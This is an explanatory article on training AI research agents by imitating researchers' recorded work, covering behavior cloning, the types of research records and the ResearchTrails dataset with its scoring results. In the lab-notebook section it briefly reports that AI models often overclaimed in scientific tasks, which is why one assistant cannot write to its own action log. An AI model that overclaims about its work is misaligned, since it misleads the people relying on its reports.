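# Training AI research agents by imitating the recorded work of researchers

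## What does it mean to train a research agent by imitation, and why try it?

A research agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model (a program that learns to continue text), that carries out research tasks over many steps. It reads papers, writes and runs code, and uses the results to decide what to try next. One way to train such a system, called imitation learning, is to collect examples of people doing the same kind of work and have the system copy them. Its early successes came outside science, in tasks such as driving. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, described ALVINN, a neural network that took input from a video camera and a laser rangefinder. It learned to steer a modified van in under five minutes, using only a human driver's responses to the road.

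Language models made it possible to apply the same method to work at a computer. In the OpenAI project *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues collected about 6,000 sessions in which people answered questions using a purpose-built web browser. At each step of a session, GPT-3 received a text containing the question, the past actions and the current web page, with an empty slot at the end for the next action. The team trained it to fill the slot with the command the person had issued, such as a search or a click on a link. Training a research agent by imitation works the same way, with a research project in place of a web search.

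A research record is anything researchers leave behind while working, such as notebook pages, code changes or experiment logs. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of what a researcher saw and did in one project. The demonstrator is the researcher whose work was recorded, and the imitator is the model trained to copy it. The imitator learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next action in a given situation. The technical literature usually calls the demonstrator the "expert", but the expert need not be good at the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a theoretical study of the method, defines the expert as an arbitrary policy.

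### Behavior cloning, step by step

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace back to the late 1980s. It turns copying into an ordinary prediction exercise. The developer cuts every trajectory into pairs, each consisting of the history up to some point and the action that came next, and trains the policy to predict the action from the history. Write hₜ for the history at step t, aₜ for the action the demonstrator took, and π(aₜ | hₜ) for the probability the policy gives to that action. Training then adjusts the policy to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

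L = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The sum runs over every step of every trajectory in the data. Each term is zero if the imitator gave probability 1 to the action the demonstrator took, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Foster and colleagues point out that the same loss underlies ordinary language-model training, where the "action" is the next piece of text. For a language model, then, behavior cloning amounts to supervised fine-tuning (further training on example outputs) with demonstrations as the examples, and Nakano and colleagues treat the two names as equivalent. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the loss to research. Each action is a short description of a decision some researcher made, and the history consists of an initial instruction and the decisions before it.

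In this invented example, a researcher is training a model to recognize plant diseases from photographs of leaves. The model overfits, meaning it has learned its training photographs too closely. It gets 99% of them right, but only 71% of a separate validation set. The researcher takes five steps. The history at each step is everything in the earlier rows plus the new observation, and the probabilities are made up.

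| Step | New observation | Recorded next action | Imitator's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% correct in training, 71% in validation | Plot both error curves over time | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Validation error falls at first, then rises | Add dropout | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Validation accuracy is 72%, hardly better | Inspect misclassified photographs | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 4 | Most errors come from a second camera | Vary color and brightness in training | 0.25 | 1.39 |
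| 5 | Validation accuracy rises to 80% | Remove dropout and retrain, as a check | 0.20 | 1.61 |

By step 3, the researcher has tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, and it has barely helped. Given that history, the imitator might assign probability 0.50 to stronger dropout, 0.25 to collecting more photographs, 0.10 to inspecting the misclassified ones and 0.15 to everything else. The researcher inspected the misclassified photographs, so the loss for this step is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. Training adjusts the imitator's parameters to make that choice more probable. If its probability rose to 0.40, the loss would fall to 0.92, and because probabilities sum to one, the alternatives together would become less likely in similar situations.

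The five losses add up to 6.91, which is −ln(0.001), so the imitator assigned a probability of one in a thousand to the researcher's whole series of choices, given the situations the researcher met. Minimizing the loss means making the recorded trajectories as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

A language model writes its action out as text, so the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If the imitator gives 0.20 to "Inspect", then 0.625 to "misclassified" and 0.80 to "photographs", the product is the 0.10 in the table. The same decision in other words ("look at the errors by eye") therefore counts as a different action. Another limitation, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain, is that the imitator receives only the action the expert selected, not how confident the expert was in the alternatives. If the researcher almost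 chose to collect more photographs instead, the training pair does not record that.

The loss also doesn't depend on the final accuracy of 80%, except as part of what the researcher had seen before step 5. Training would have pushed the imitator towards inspecting the photographs just as strongly even if the inspection had been useless. Once the imitator works alone, its history consists of its own actions, so early mistakes can lead it into situations no demonstrator recorded, a problem known as compounding error.

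In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a score instead of examples. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score measures the result of the research, it is called an outcome reward. For the leaf project, the model might run the entire project hundreds of times, with the final validation accuracy as its reward. Most research has no ready-made score like this, so someone has to construct one. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), on teaching models to redo published work, describes designing the reward as a key challenge. In its set-up, one model writes a grading rubric for each task. A judge model with access to the agent's code and the original paper's plot then grades every attempt three times to reduce noise. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) instead derives its reward from citations. Imitation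 requires neither a score nor trial and error, but an outcome reward can favor a good move that no demonstrator made.

### Why research lacks a checker

The trouble with scores is worse in research than in most fields where AI has done well. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) observes that AI has advanced fastest where its output can be checked, such as by tests for code, formal verifiers for proofs, and experimental constraints for protein structures. Some research output can be checked too, as validation accuracy does in the leaf project. But before running an experiment, someone has to decide which untested idea deserves the time, and no comparable check exists for that decision. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction. Software can verify the execution of research, since code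 either runs or fails, but the survey's main example of a task without verification is setting the direction of research. Models have done badly even at the narrower task of judging an existing proposal. The survey cites SoundnessBench, a test with 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, on which twelve leading models were too optimistic to serve as standalone judges of rigor.

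Human judgments could replace an automatic check, but they are noisy and slow. Gong, Li and Zhou cite a pooled analysis of 48 studies of peer review in which agreement between reviewers was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Citations average over many more readers, but they take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections as well as on the idea. A developer who used citations to reward a model for choosing a good question would have to wait for them, and could not be sure they reflected the question's quality.

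The outcome of a single trajectory also does not show whether a decision along the way was good, because the quality of the execution and the environment affect the outcome too, as Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Tasteful Agent*. For example, a well-chosen experiment can fail because of a software bug. They therefore look for pairs of attempts at one task that match up to some point and then diverge, so that the difference in outcome comes mainly from the choice made at that point. They built 502 questions from these pairs and from single runs in which an AI agent gave up one direction for a better one, then asked 14 models to choose a direction without seeing what came later.

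The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7% across engineering and research tasks. Guessing would score 25%, because a model must choose correctly between two options in both orders. Accuracy across all the models fell from 62.3% where a decisive fact was already visible to 21.0% where only further work could settle the matter. Pan and colleagues gave two of the models a larger reasoning budget, but it made little difference. The 21.0% doesn't necessarily reflect poor judgment, since some of these forks may be impossible for anyone to predict. But the results suggest that asking a current model to think longer won't be enough to build the missing checker. Comparing parallel attempts is more promising, but it requires repeating the same task, which an agent can easily do on a benchmark but human researchers seldom have the time or money to do.

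Imitation can train a research agent without a score for its work. Foster and colleagues motivate imitation learning by noting that in many domains it is simple to demonstrate a behavior but hard to write down a reward that would produce it. Experienced researchers choose questions and experiments every week without being able to state the rule they follow, and behavior cloning needs only examples of those choices.

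Some evidence suggests that a model can learn unstated judgment from a record of choices. Gong, Li and Zhou trained a small model on 4,479 short research pitches from management research, each stripped of methods, results and names and labelled with the tier of the journal that had published the work. The model then placed 59.2% of 120 new pitches in the correct one of four tiers. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties, and leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. This is limited evidence for training research agents, because a journal's tier is a proxy for the quality of an idea, and the model learned to reproduce a field's verdicts on completed work, which is very different from choosing the next experiment in an unfinished project.

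Imitation still requires someone to judge quality, but earlier, when choosing whose work to copy. This is probably easier than scoring every experiment, since a research community has some idea of who does good work, but reputations depend partly on the same reviews and citations.

### Why finished papers are a poor substitute

The scientific literature seems like the natural place to start learning from what researchers did, because it is enormous and scientists have already sorted and edited it. But the immunologist Peter Medawar argued in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964, though later writers date it to 1963), that the scientific paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" that led to the work. He was not accusing scientists of reporting false facts.

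Medawar was criticizing the standard biology paper of his day, which introduced the field and previous work, described the methods, and then presented the results as if the author had expected nothing in particular. The author asked whether the data meant anything only in the discussion at the end. Medawar thought this order reflected a mistaken theory of science, induction, which holds that general truths grow out of unprejudiced observation. He argued that all experimental work starts with some expectation about how it will turn out, and that this expectation determines which observations count as relevant and which experiments a scientist does. Because the format hid the expectation until the end, he proposed printing the discussion first.

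This is a serious loss for an imitator, because the expectation connects a history to the next action. Papers also lose the order of events. Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, writes that the data in a paper's first figure often come from the last experiment, and that papers leave out the options the scientists did not pursue. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, how a thinker arrives at a result, from the context of justification, how the thinker defends it in public. *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories* accepts that research papers belong to the context of justification, and that their authors rearrange the sequence of the work and tidy up their motives for particular experiments.

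If the leaf project were published, the account would probably read something like this: the photographs came from two cameras, so the researcher varied color and brightness during training, and validation accuracy rose from 71% to 80%. This is accurate, but it omits the failed attempt with dropout and step 3, where the researcher does not yet know the cause and decides to go and look. If a developer split this account into histories and next actions, the two cameras would already be in the history. An imitator trained on it would practice applying a remedy to a known cause, but not finding the cause.

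Medawar admitted to some exaggeration, and both he and Tregoning argue from experience, without quantitative evidence. Papers also remain a good source of the facts and methods that a research agent needs. But a developer who wants to capture the order in which a discovery happened has to use the records that researchers leave while they work, and these present four difficulties. Researchers record little of their work in enough detail for a model to copy it. The records they do make and keep tend to cover successful, tidy work, so many failures are missing. The records usually contain decisions without the observations, knowledge and arguments behind them. And a model that learns by imitating researchers may never do better than they could.

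## Which records of research can a model learn from, and what does each leave out?

Behavior cloning needs only the situation and the action at each step, but a good record also contains the reason for the action and its result, which usually becomes part of the next situation. When the researcher in the leaf project inspected the misclassified photographs, the reason might have been that they suspected the errors had a common cause, and the result was that they discovered the second camera. Few records contain all four, mostly because researchers keep them for other purposes, such as proving when they did something or restoring a working version of the code.

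### Lab notebooks

A traditional lab notebook is a bound book of dated pages where a scientist writes down procedures, measurements and remarks. Electronic notebooks add search, automatic timestamps and links to data files. Either kind is likely to include reasons for decisions, because the scientist is writing for a later reader. But the scientist chooses what to include. An entry such as "repeated with new buffer" may be enough for a colleague at the next bench, but a model can learn very little from it. Scientists may also write the page at the end of the day, once they know how the experiment turned out, so their description of the situation can include facts they didn't have when they made the decision.

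A notebook is therefore its author's account of the work, and it can be wrong. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe an AI research assistant that their company designed with this problem in mind. The assistant keeps a notebook of linked hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions, and can add entries but not erase them. The application separately logs the assistant's actions and the files they touched, and the assistant has no tool for writing to that log. The team had reason to keep the two apart, because overclaiming was the most common failure in its earlier test of nine models on scientific requests, appearing in 31.4% of assessments.

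A model could learn from both records, taking the reasons from the notebook and the actions from the log. In this case, though, it would be copying an AI system. A human scientist's notebook seldom comes with an independent log of everything the scientist did.

### Code commits

Much of the research that involves writing and running programs is recorded in Git, a system that stores successive versions of a project's files. Each time researchers save a version, called a commit, they attach a short message. Comparing a commit with the one before it shows exactly what action the researcher took, line by line, and the earlier code shows part of the situation they were in. The message may give a reason for the change, but it can be as short as "fix loss". Results are often missing, because researchers tend to keep large output files out of Git.

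The Git history can also be incomplete or misleadingly tidy. Researchers can combine commits or rewrite old ones before they share the project. An experiment that only changes a command-line setting may leave no commit.

Gong and colleagues, who extracted research decisions from Git, give some idea of how much is missing. They matched 5,037 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, with public code repositories. Of these repositories, 2,690 (53%) had fewer than five commits before the paper appeared online, and another 1,262 had histories starting less than 30 days before the paper. Many of these teams probably developed their code elsewhere and uploaded it when it was nearly finished. Even in the repositories that passed all the filters, 57% of commits were irrelevant to any research decision.

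### Computational notebooks

A computational notebook, such as a Jupyter notebook, combines blocks of code with their output and ordinary text. At best, it contains nearly what a model needs to imitate a researcher: a chart, a sentence about what is odd in it, and the code the researcher wrote in response. But it doesn't reliably preserve the order of events. A researcher can run the blocks in any order, edit a block after seeing its output, and delete blocks that led nowhere. The file keeps only the latest state, so the chart that prompted a change may disappear as soon as the researcher runs the corrected code.

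Rerunning a notebook to recover missing outputs usually fails. Brueckner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Samuel and Mietchen of published biomedical notebooks. Of the 10,388 notebooks whose declared software could still be installed, only 1,203 (12%) ran to the end without an error, and 879 (8%) reproduced the original result. Missing or unusable software libraries were the most common cause of failure. These figures measure whether a notebook still works, not how much of the research it contains, since a broken notebook can still display the outputs its author saved.

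Developers sometimes discard those outputs themselves. Gong and colleagues kept only the code from notebooks, because rerunning a notebook can change much of the file even when the research hasn't changed. For practical reasons, they also stored little more about log files and saved models than each file's location and whether it had changed. A dataset built this way can lack results that the researchers had committed.

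### Experiment trackers and training logbooks

An experiment tracker, such as the widely used Weights & Biases in machine learning, records an experiment's settings and measurements while it runs. Once a researcher has set it up, it takes little further effort. It also keeps unsuccessful runs unless somebody deletes them, so it is an excellent source of results. It usually doesn't record why the researcher launched a run. In an online discussion started by nharada, one commenter said that trackers and Jupyter notebooks are not so good for notes and ideas, which the commenter keeps in Google Docs instead.

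That discussion was about the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in May 2022. Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it would publish all its notes on the model's development, including the full logbook. According to the reference page *OPT-175B*, the logbook has 114 pages and documents the engineers on call during training, which lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. Commenters in the discussion noted that the team used no special software and added each new entry at the top of a document. They quoted a line in which the cloud provider is said to have "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to replenish the spare machines.

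The decisions in such a record can be instructive. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarizes some of them in a passage that gives the situation, the action, the reason and the result. At times the training loss diverged, meaning that it shot up instead of continuing to fall. The team found that it could recover by restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. It had also noticed that divergences coincided with two warning signs in the model's internal numbers, so it chose restart points where those numbers looked healthy.

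The paper describes other changes more briefly. In one of several attempts to deal with divergences, the team switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress level off quickly, and switched back. The paper doesn't explain why they thought the switch might help. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to the logbook for the exact details of another change, a tighter limit on the size of training updates.

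A model trained on the OPT logbook would also learn a lot about hardware failures. These led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Keeping a large training run going is useful work for a research agent, but only a small part of research. There are also few such logbooks. A list in ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) contains six projects from 2021 to 2023, including OPT. Meta also released the logbooks for the smaller OPT models in June 2022, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta open sources OPT-66B*.

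Marin, an openly run laboratory that develops language models, logs its experiments as public issues, which are discussion pages attached to a code repository. Researchers can open an issue before they run an experiment and write down what they expect and why. Colleagues can object on the same page, and the researchers can add the results later. The code changes and detailed measurements are generally stored elsewhere, so a developer who wants to train a model on these records would have to link each issue to the right commits and experiment-tracker entries.

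### Keystrokes, screens and speech

All the records so far depend on a researcher deciding to save or write something. Automatic recording captures the work between those points. For *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that recorded edits in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. Ten computer science graduate students used it for four months while writing five papers. The dataset contains 61,504 writing actions, each with the text before and after the edit, the time, the author and a label for the writer's intention.

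In a sample entry, the writer corrects "expct" to "aspect", and the label is "fluency". The scheme has 15 such labels, grouped into planning, implementation and revision. Text production accounts for 57.4% of the actions, clarity for 11.5% and idea organization for only 0.5%. Annotators assigned the labels afterwards from the edits, so the labels don't record the writer's own reasons. They also describe the purpose of an edit in very general terms. One example for the label "scientific accuracy" is a change to the value of a correlation coefficient. The record contains the new number, but not the analysis that showed the old one was wrong.

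Le and colleagues acknowledge that their extension missed any outlining, drafting or brainstorming outside the editor, and suggest adding screen recordings, think-aloud records or writing journals. They attribute the small number of participants partly to privacy, since raw keystrokes expose a person's thinking as it happens. Adding screen recordings would increase this privacy concern because they expose even more than keystrokes.

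A screen recording can capture nearly everything a researcher looks at on the computer, including papers, charts and error messages. Someone then has to convert the video into actions, for example by working out which button a click landed on. The WebGPT team avoided this step by using a purpose-built browser. Neither method captures conversations away from the computer, or the reason a researcher studied a chart for five minutes and then closed it.

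A think-aloud record can supply that explanation, because the researcher says what they are thinking while they work. It needs to be paired with another record, since people rarely describe every file they open or every number they see. The reasons they give may also not be their real ones.

The table summarizes what each record typically contains. A careful researcher can do better, particularly in the column for reasons.

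| Record | Situation | Action | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab notebook | Selected observations | Description in words | Often | Often, sometimes only a summary |
| Code commits | State of the code | Exact changes to files | Short message at most | Rarely |
| Computational notebook | Latest charts and tables | Latest version of the code | Sometimes, in text blocks | Saved outputs |
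| Experiment tracker | Earlier runs | Settings of each run | Rarely | Detailed measurements |
| Training logbook | Problems during the run | Description in words | Often | Often, in a later entry |
| Public issue | Background and discussion | Proposed experiment | Often | If someone reports back |
| Keystroke record | Text before the edit | Every edit | No, only labels added later | Text after the edit |
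| Screen recording | Whatever is on the screen | Visible, but hard to extract | No | If it appears on the screen |
| Think-aloud record | What the person mentions | What the person mentions | Yes, as spoken | What the person mentions |

### One decision in four records

Suppose the researcher in the leaf project notices that the model detects only 20% of the cases of one rare disease. They decide to switch to focal loss, a loss function that gives extra weight to photographs that are hard for the model to classify.

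A keystroke record of this decision might contain 300 edits over twenty minutes. Most are ordinary typing, but some show the researcher starting to write a different remedy, a fixed extra weight for the rare disease, and deleting it before running it. The commit contains one removed line, one new line and the message "change loss". It doesn't include the first remedy because the researcher never saved it.

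In the experiment tracker, run 47 uses the old loss function and run 48 uses focal loss. Run 48 finds more of the rare cases, 55%, but overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. The tracker doesn't show which number the researcher cared about, so a model that saw only the tracker might reasonably conclude that the change had failed. The lab notebook resolves this by recording the problem and the reason for the change: "Missing most of the rare disease. Fixed weights too crude, trying focal loss." But it leaves out the code and settings needed to rebuild the experiment.

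Together, the four records give a nearly complete training example. Matching them takes work because the notebook entry may have only a date, and the researcher may have launched run 48 before making the commit. Timestamps and version numbers help if every tool saves them. A developer who has only one of the records must either train on an incomplete example or guess the rest.

### Choosing the unit of action

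It is also unclear in this example what counts as one action. The researcher made one decision, but the keystroke record contains 300 edits, and a published paper might reduce the whole episode to the words "we use focal loss". Behavior cloning can use steps of any size, so the developer has to choose a size before training starts.

Existing datasets differ greatly in how many steps they record per project. ScholaWrite has about 12,300 edits per paper. The repositories that Gong and colleagues selected have on average about 190 commits each, and the median project in their final dataset has 15 research decisions. The first figure comes from writing and the other two from programming, but together they show how much the count depends on the unit chosen.

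If the steps are too small, most of the training goes into predicting things that have little to do with research. The loss adds up over all steps, so a choice that takes 10 of 300 edits contributes little to the total, unless those edits are unusually hard to predict. High scores can also be misleading when the steps are this small. Le and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to produce the text after an edit from the text before it and the intention behind it. The similarity between the model's output and the human version rose from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. But an edit often changes only a few characters, so a model can score well by copying nearly all of its input.

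The same model did poorly when it had to choose its own intentions and revise a document 100 times in a row. It used a wider variety of intentions than the original Llama and alternated between drafting and revising more like people do. But its edits matched its chosen intention in only about 16 of the 100 steps, compared with 38 for the original, and all three human evaluators preferred the original for fluency and coherence. The test shows that a model can learn to alternate between drafting and revising as people do without writing well, but it used only four starting documents and one small model, so the size of the steps may not be the main cause of the poor results.

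Steps can also be too large. If a finished paper counts as a single action, the situation is everything the authors knew before starting the work, and the model gets no practice at responding to a surprising result partway through. It also has far fewer examples to learn from.

Gong and colleagues chose an intermediate unit, a change to a project's method, experiments or ablations (tests that remove or vary one component to measure its effect). They considered single commits too low-level. In their example, the decision to study a new version of a component called the router is spread over three commits. One changes the router, another updates the training script and a third plots the results. A single commit can also contain several decisions, so splitting the history at every commit would not have separated one decision from the next.

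Units of this size require judgment about where one decision ends and the next begins. Le and colleagues had two people label about 1,000 keystrokes by intention, and their agreement was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. Gong and colleagues used a language model to group commits, so the imitator learns partly from what that model treats as a research decision. Larger units also leave more work for the agent. A program can carry out a recorded edit directly, but another part of the system must turn an instruction like "study a new router" into code.

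A developer who is collecting new records can put off choosing a step size by saving the smallest steps with their times and grouping them later. ScholaWrite allows this to some extent. It analyzes the same edits both as short stretches with a single intention and as whole working sessions, 57% of which involve three or more intentions. Smaller steps can't be recovered from a record that kept only larger ones, so a commit that says "change loss" doesn't show the first remedy that the researcher deleted.

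## How is a commit history turned into training data, and what has that achieved?

ResearchTrails, a dataset that Gong and colleagues built from the Git histories behind machine learning papers, provides the most direct test of learning from researchers' recorded decisions. Each entry is the trajectory of one project, written as a list of decisions such as adding a term to the training objective or testing on another dataset. In one experiment, a model read lessons drawn from the trajectories of earlier projects before predicting the next decision in a new one. In the other, the team trained a small model on the trajectories to make such predictions without the lessons.

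### From repository to trajectory

The first step is to find papers whose code history shows the research in progress. Gong and colleagues started with 15,234 papers from the 2022 to 2025 NeurIPS conferences and searched the main text of each for a link to GitHub, a website that hosts Git repositories. Because papers often link to other people's software, they kept a repository only if its introductory page contained the paper's full title. They then removed most of the matched repositories because their histories were too short, and kept the rest only if at least two commit messages contained research-related keywords.

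When someone copies a repository on GitHub, the copy includes the original's commit history, so a project that builds on another team's code could appear to include that team's research. The pipeline therefore excludes all commits made before the copy, unless the original repository also mentions the paper, which probably means the authors moved their own project.

| Stage | Number left | Share of all papers |
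|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS papers, 2022–2025 | 15,234 | 100% |
| Papers matched with their own repository | 5,037 | 33% |
| Repositories with a usable history | 677 | 4.4% |
| Finished trajectories | 599 | 3.9% |

The second step stores the code changes as evidence. The pipeline saves the text of each new file, up to a size limit, and then only the changes to that file. It stops at the end of the month the paper went online.

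A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reads this evidence in chronological order, one batch of commits at a time, along with the decisions it has found so far. It labels each commit as irrelevant, supporting or revising a known decision, starting a new one, containing several, or uncertain. Uncertain commits stay on a separate list until later ones make their purpose clear. For example, the purpose of a new component may be unclear until a later commit uses it in an experiment. Only 4.4% of commits started a single new decision, and another 14.0% contained several decisions. The process took 8,543 calls to the model with an average input of about 143,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 1.2 billion tokens in total.

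GPT-5.6 Sol also receives the paper's title and abstract so that it can identify which changes concern the paper's contribution. Its instructions forbid it to reconstruct decisions from the title and abstract, or to invent motives, observations or failed experiments. This is sensible because a model given a project's outcome could easily make up a plausible reason for every step. But the model still has the outcome when it selects which changes count as research, so the trajectories may favor changes that led towards the published method.

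In the last step, a program checks the quotations from code changes that the model must give to support each decision. A decision has 7.5 quotations on average. The program discards any quotation that doesn't exactly match the stored code, and rejects any decision left with none. This catches invented code, but it can't establish that a real code change amounts to the decision the model describes. The study doesn't report that the researchers whose repositories it used checked any of the decisions.

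Each decision also gets two labels, a category and an outcome. Of the 13,271 decisions, 39% are categorized as "method", 51% as "experiment" (a change in how the team evaluates its proposal), and 9% as "ablation". The outcome is "retained" if the decision is still in effect at the end of the history (76.3%), "superseded" if a later decision replaced it (12.1%), and "abandoned" if the team dropped it without a clear successor (11.5%). The model must choose "retained" whenever it finds no evidence of the other two, so the true share of discarded decisions is probably higher. A retained decision also isn't necessarily a good one, since the team may never have gone back to test it.

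### What a finished trajectory looks like

One trajectory in the dataset belongs to *Curvature Tuning*, a paper about adjusting a trained neural network by changing a single number in its activation functions, the formulas that shape the output of each unit. It starts on September 6, 2024, when the researchers replace the standard formula, ReLU, with a smoother one. On September 9 they train small test networks at different degrees of smoothness, and on September 10 they replace the new formula with another. Later that month they try adding a different amount of noise to each class of training images, an idea they eventually abandon. In November they combine two formulas into the one the final method uses.

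This follows the research much more closely than a finished paper would, but the results are missing because the pipeline leaves out notebook outputs and log contents. The reader learns that the researchers trained test networks and then changed the formula, but can't tell whether they changed it because the networks did badly or because they had a better idea.

In the ResearchTrails format, the leaf project's history before the researcher inspected the misclassified photographs would show that the researcher had plotted the error curves and added dropout, but not that dropout had barely helped. An imitator could learn what researchers usually do after adding dropout, but not how to act differently depending on whether it worked, because the two histories would look the same.

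Even a complete history of decisions includes some that achieved little. Another trajectory follows a project that speeds up a model by merging tokens with similar content. The researchers repeatedly changed the score that determines which tokens to merge, and several times went back to an earlier version. On March 5, 2024, they replaced each token's average score with the sum plus the average. This multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. An imitator trained by behavior cloning gets no signal that this step was different from the others.

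### Scoring a predicted decision

To test a prediction, Gong and colleagues need to compare it with what the researchers did next. The probability of the recorded text would be a poor measure, since the same decision can appear in many different words. They use a next-decision match instead. A judge model reads the earlier decisions, the actual next decision and the prediction, then gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: the component (the part of the project that the decision concerns), the operation (what the decision does to it) and the specification (the concrete choices, such as a number or the name of a dataset). The match is the sum of the first two, so it runs from 0 to 4. The team leaves out the specification because it regards, for instance, raising the batch size to 16 and raising it to 32 as the same strategy. (The batch size is the number of examples a model processes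 in each training step.)

Suppose the researchers replaced their optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training, with AdamW, and the prediction was to compare AdamW with the current optimizer before choosing. Both concern the optimizer, so the component gets 2 points. Comparing is related to replacing but different, so the operation gets 1 point, and the match is 3. The table gives this case and three others from the judge's instructions.

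| Actual decision | Prediction | Component | Operation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the optimizer with AdamW | Compare AdamW with the current optimizer first | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Replace the optimizer with AdamW | Replace the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Increase the batch size to 128 | Decrease it to 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Set the batch size to 32 | Set it to 128 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

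A prediction can thus get half the points for the opposite of what the researchers did, or for the same action on an unrelated part of the project. None of the systems in the study averaged as high as 2. The match score is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for judging how good any of them is.

The team checked the scoring in two ways, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 as judges. First, each judge scored the same 100 predictions repeatedly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with itself at 0.72 and Opus 5 at 0.69, and the average score barely changed. Second, Opus 5 wrote artificial predictions for 100 real decisions. Paraphrases of the real decision, intended to score 4, did so with both judges. Decisions from a neighboring area, intended to score 2, averaged 2.39 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.68 with Opus 5. Unrelated decisions, intended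 to score 0, averaged 0.10 and 0.12.

The judges can therefore recognize the same decision when it is worded differently, but they score near misses somewhat too high. Both checks also rely on AI systems throughout, so they don't show whether experienced researchers would give similar scores. Nor does a match with the researchers' choice show that the predicted decision is a good one.

### Giving a model lessons from other projects

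The first experiment changed only what the predictor, one of Google's smaller models called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could read. Gong and colleagues used 19 projects as the source of material to help it and tested it on 134 others. They gave it only the first one, two or three decisions of each test project, because its predictions improved with more history and then leveled off at about three to five decisions.

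The most successful form of help was a skill, a document of instructions that a model consults during a task. Opus 5 wrote it after reading the 19 trajectories. Under these instructions, the predictor first lists what the project already contains, such as a proposed method, data, a way of measuring results, and adjustable settings, and then applies rules for filling the gaps. For example, if the project has data but no way of measuring results, the next decision is probably to define how to score the outcomes. When no rule clearly applies, the predictor should expect a small extension or replacement of whatever the last decision changed.

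The next table compares this skill with the other forms of help. Each figure is the average match over three runs, scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the last column is the mean of the other three. The study's margins are mostly below 0.1, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Help given to the predictor | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
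| All 19 trajectories as examples | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| Two random trajectories | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| Two most relevant trajectories | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Skill from shuffled trajectories | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Skill from finished papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Skill from trajectories | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

Giving the predictor two relevant trajectories as examples raised its average from 1.33 to 1.44, while two random ones lowered it slightly. The skill helped more than the relevant examples did, perhaps because Opus 5 had already removed most of the detail specific to the 19 projects.

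The shuffled trajectories test whether the order of the decisions matters. Opus 5 wrote a skill from the same 19 projects, with each project's decisions in random order. The gain over no help was only 0.02, compared with 0.29 for the skill from the original trajectories. This suggests that the predictor benefited from knowing which decisions tend to follow which. But shuffling also creates a false order, and Opus 5 may have found rules in it that misled the predictor. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much the true order helps.

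The skill from finished papers tests whether the trajectories add anything to the published literature. It helped a good deal when the predictor had seen only one decision, but after two or three it did worse than no help, and on average it only matched the plain model. If papers contained the same lessons about the order of research as the trajectories, the skill from papers should have done about as well as the skill from trajectories. The result gives some quantitative support to Medawar's complaint that the scientific paper misrepresents how the work was done.

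Part of this gap may come from patterns in the dataset rather than the habits of researchers, because Opus 5 wrote the successful skill from decisions in exactly the same format as the test answers. A finished paper contains no information about how GPT-5.6 Sol divides a project into decisions. According to the skill, almost every next decision concerns something already in the project or an obvious missing piece related to it. The skill also includes an instruction to keep the details generic, which can't lower a score that ignores them. One way to estimate this effect would be to score a fixed guess, such as the most common type of next decision for projects at that stage, but the study doesn't do this.

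When another judge, Opus 5, scored the same predictions, the skill from trajectories again came first after one, two and three decisions. The skill's mean score was 1.83, compared with 1.55 for no help.

Gemini may also have seen some of the test projects during training, even though they were new to the skill. The papers date from 2022 to 2025 and their code is public. This would tend to raise the scores in every row, so it probably doesn't explain why the skill did better than the other forms of help. But scores could be lower on projects that began after the model was trained.

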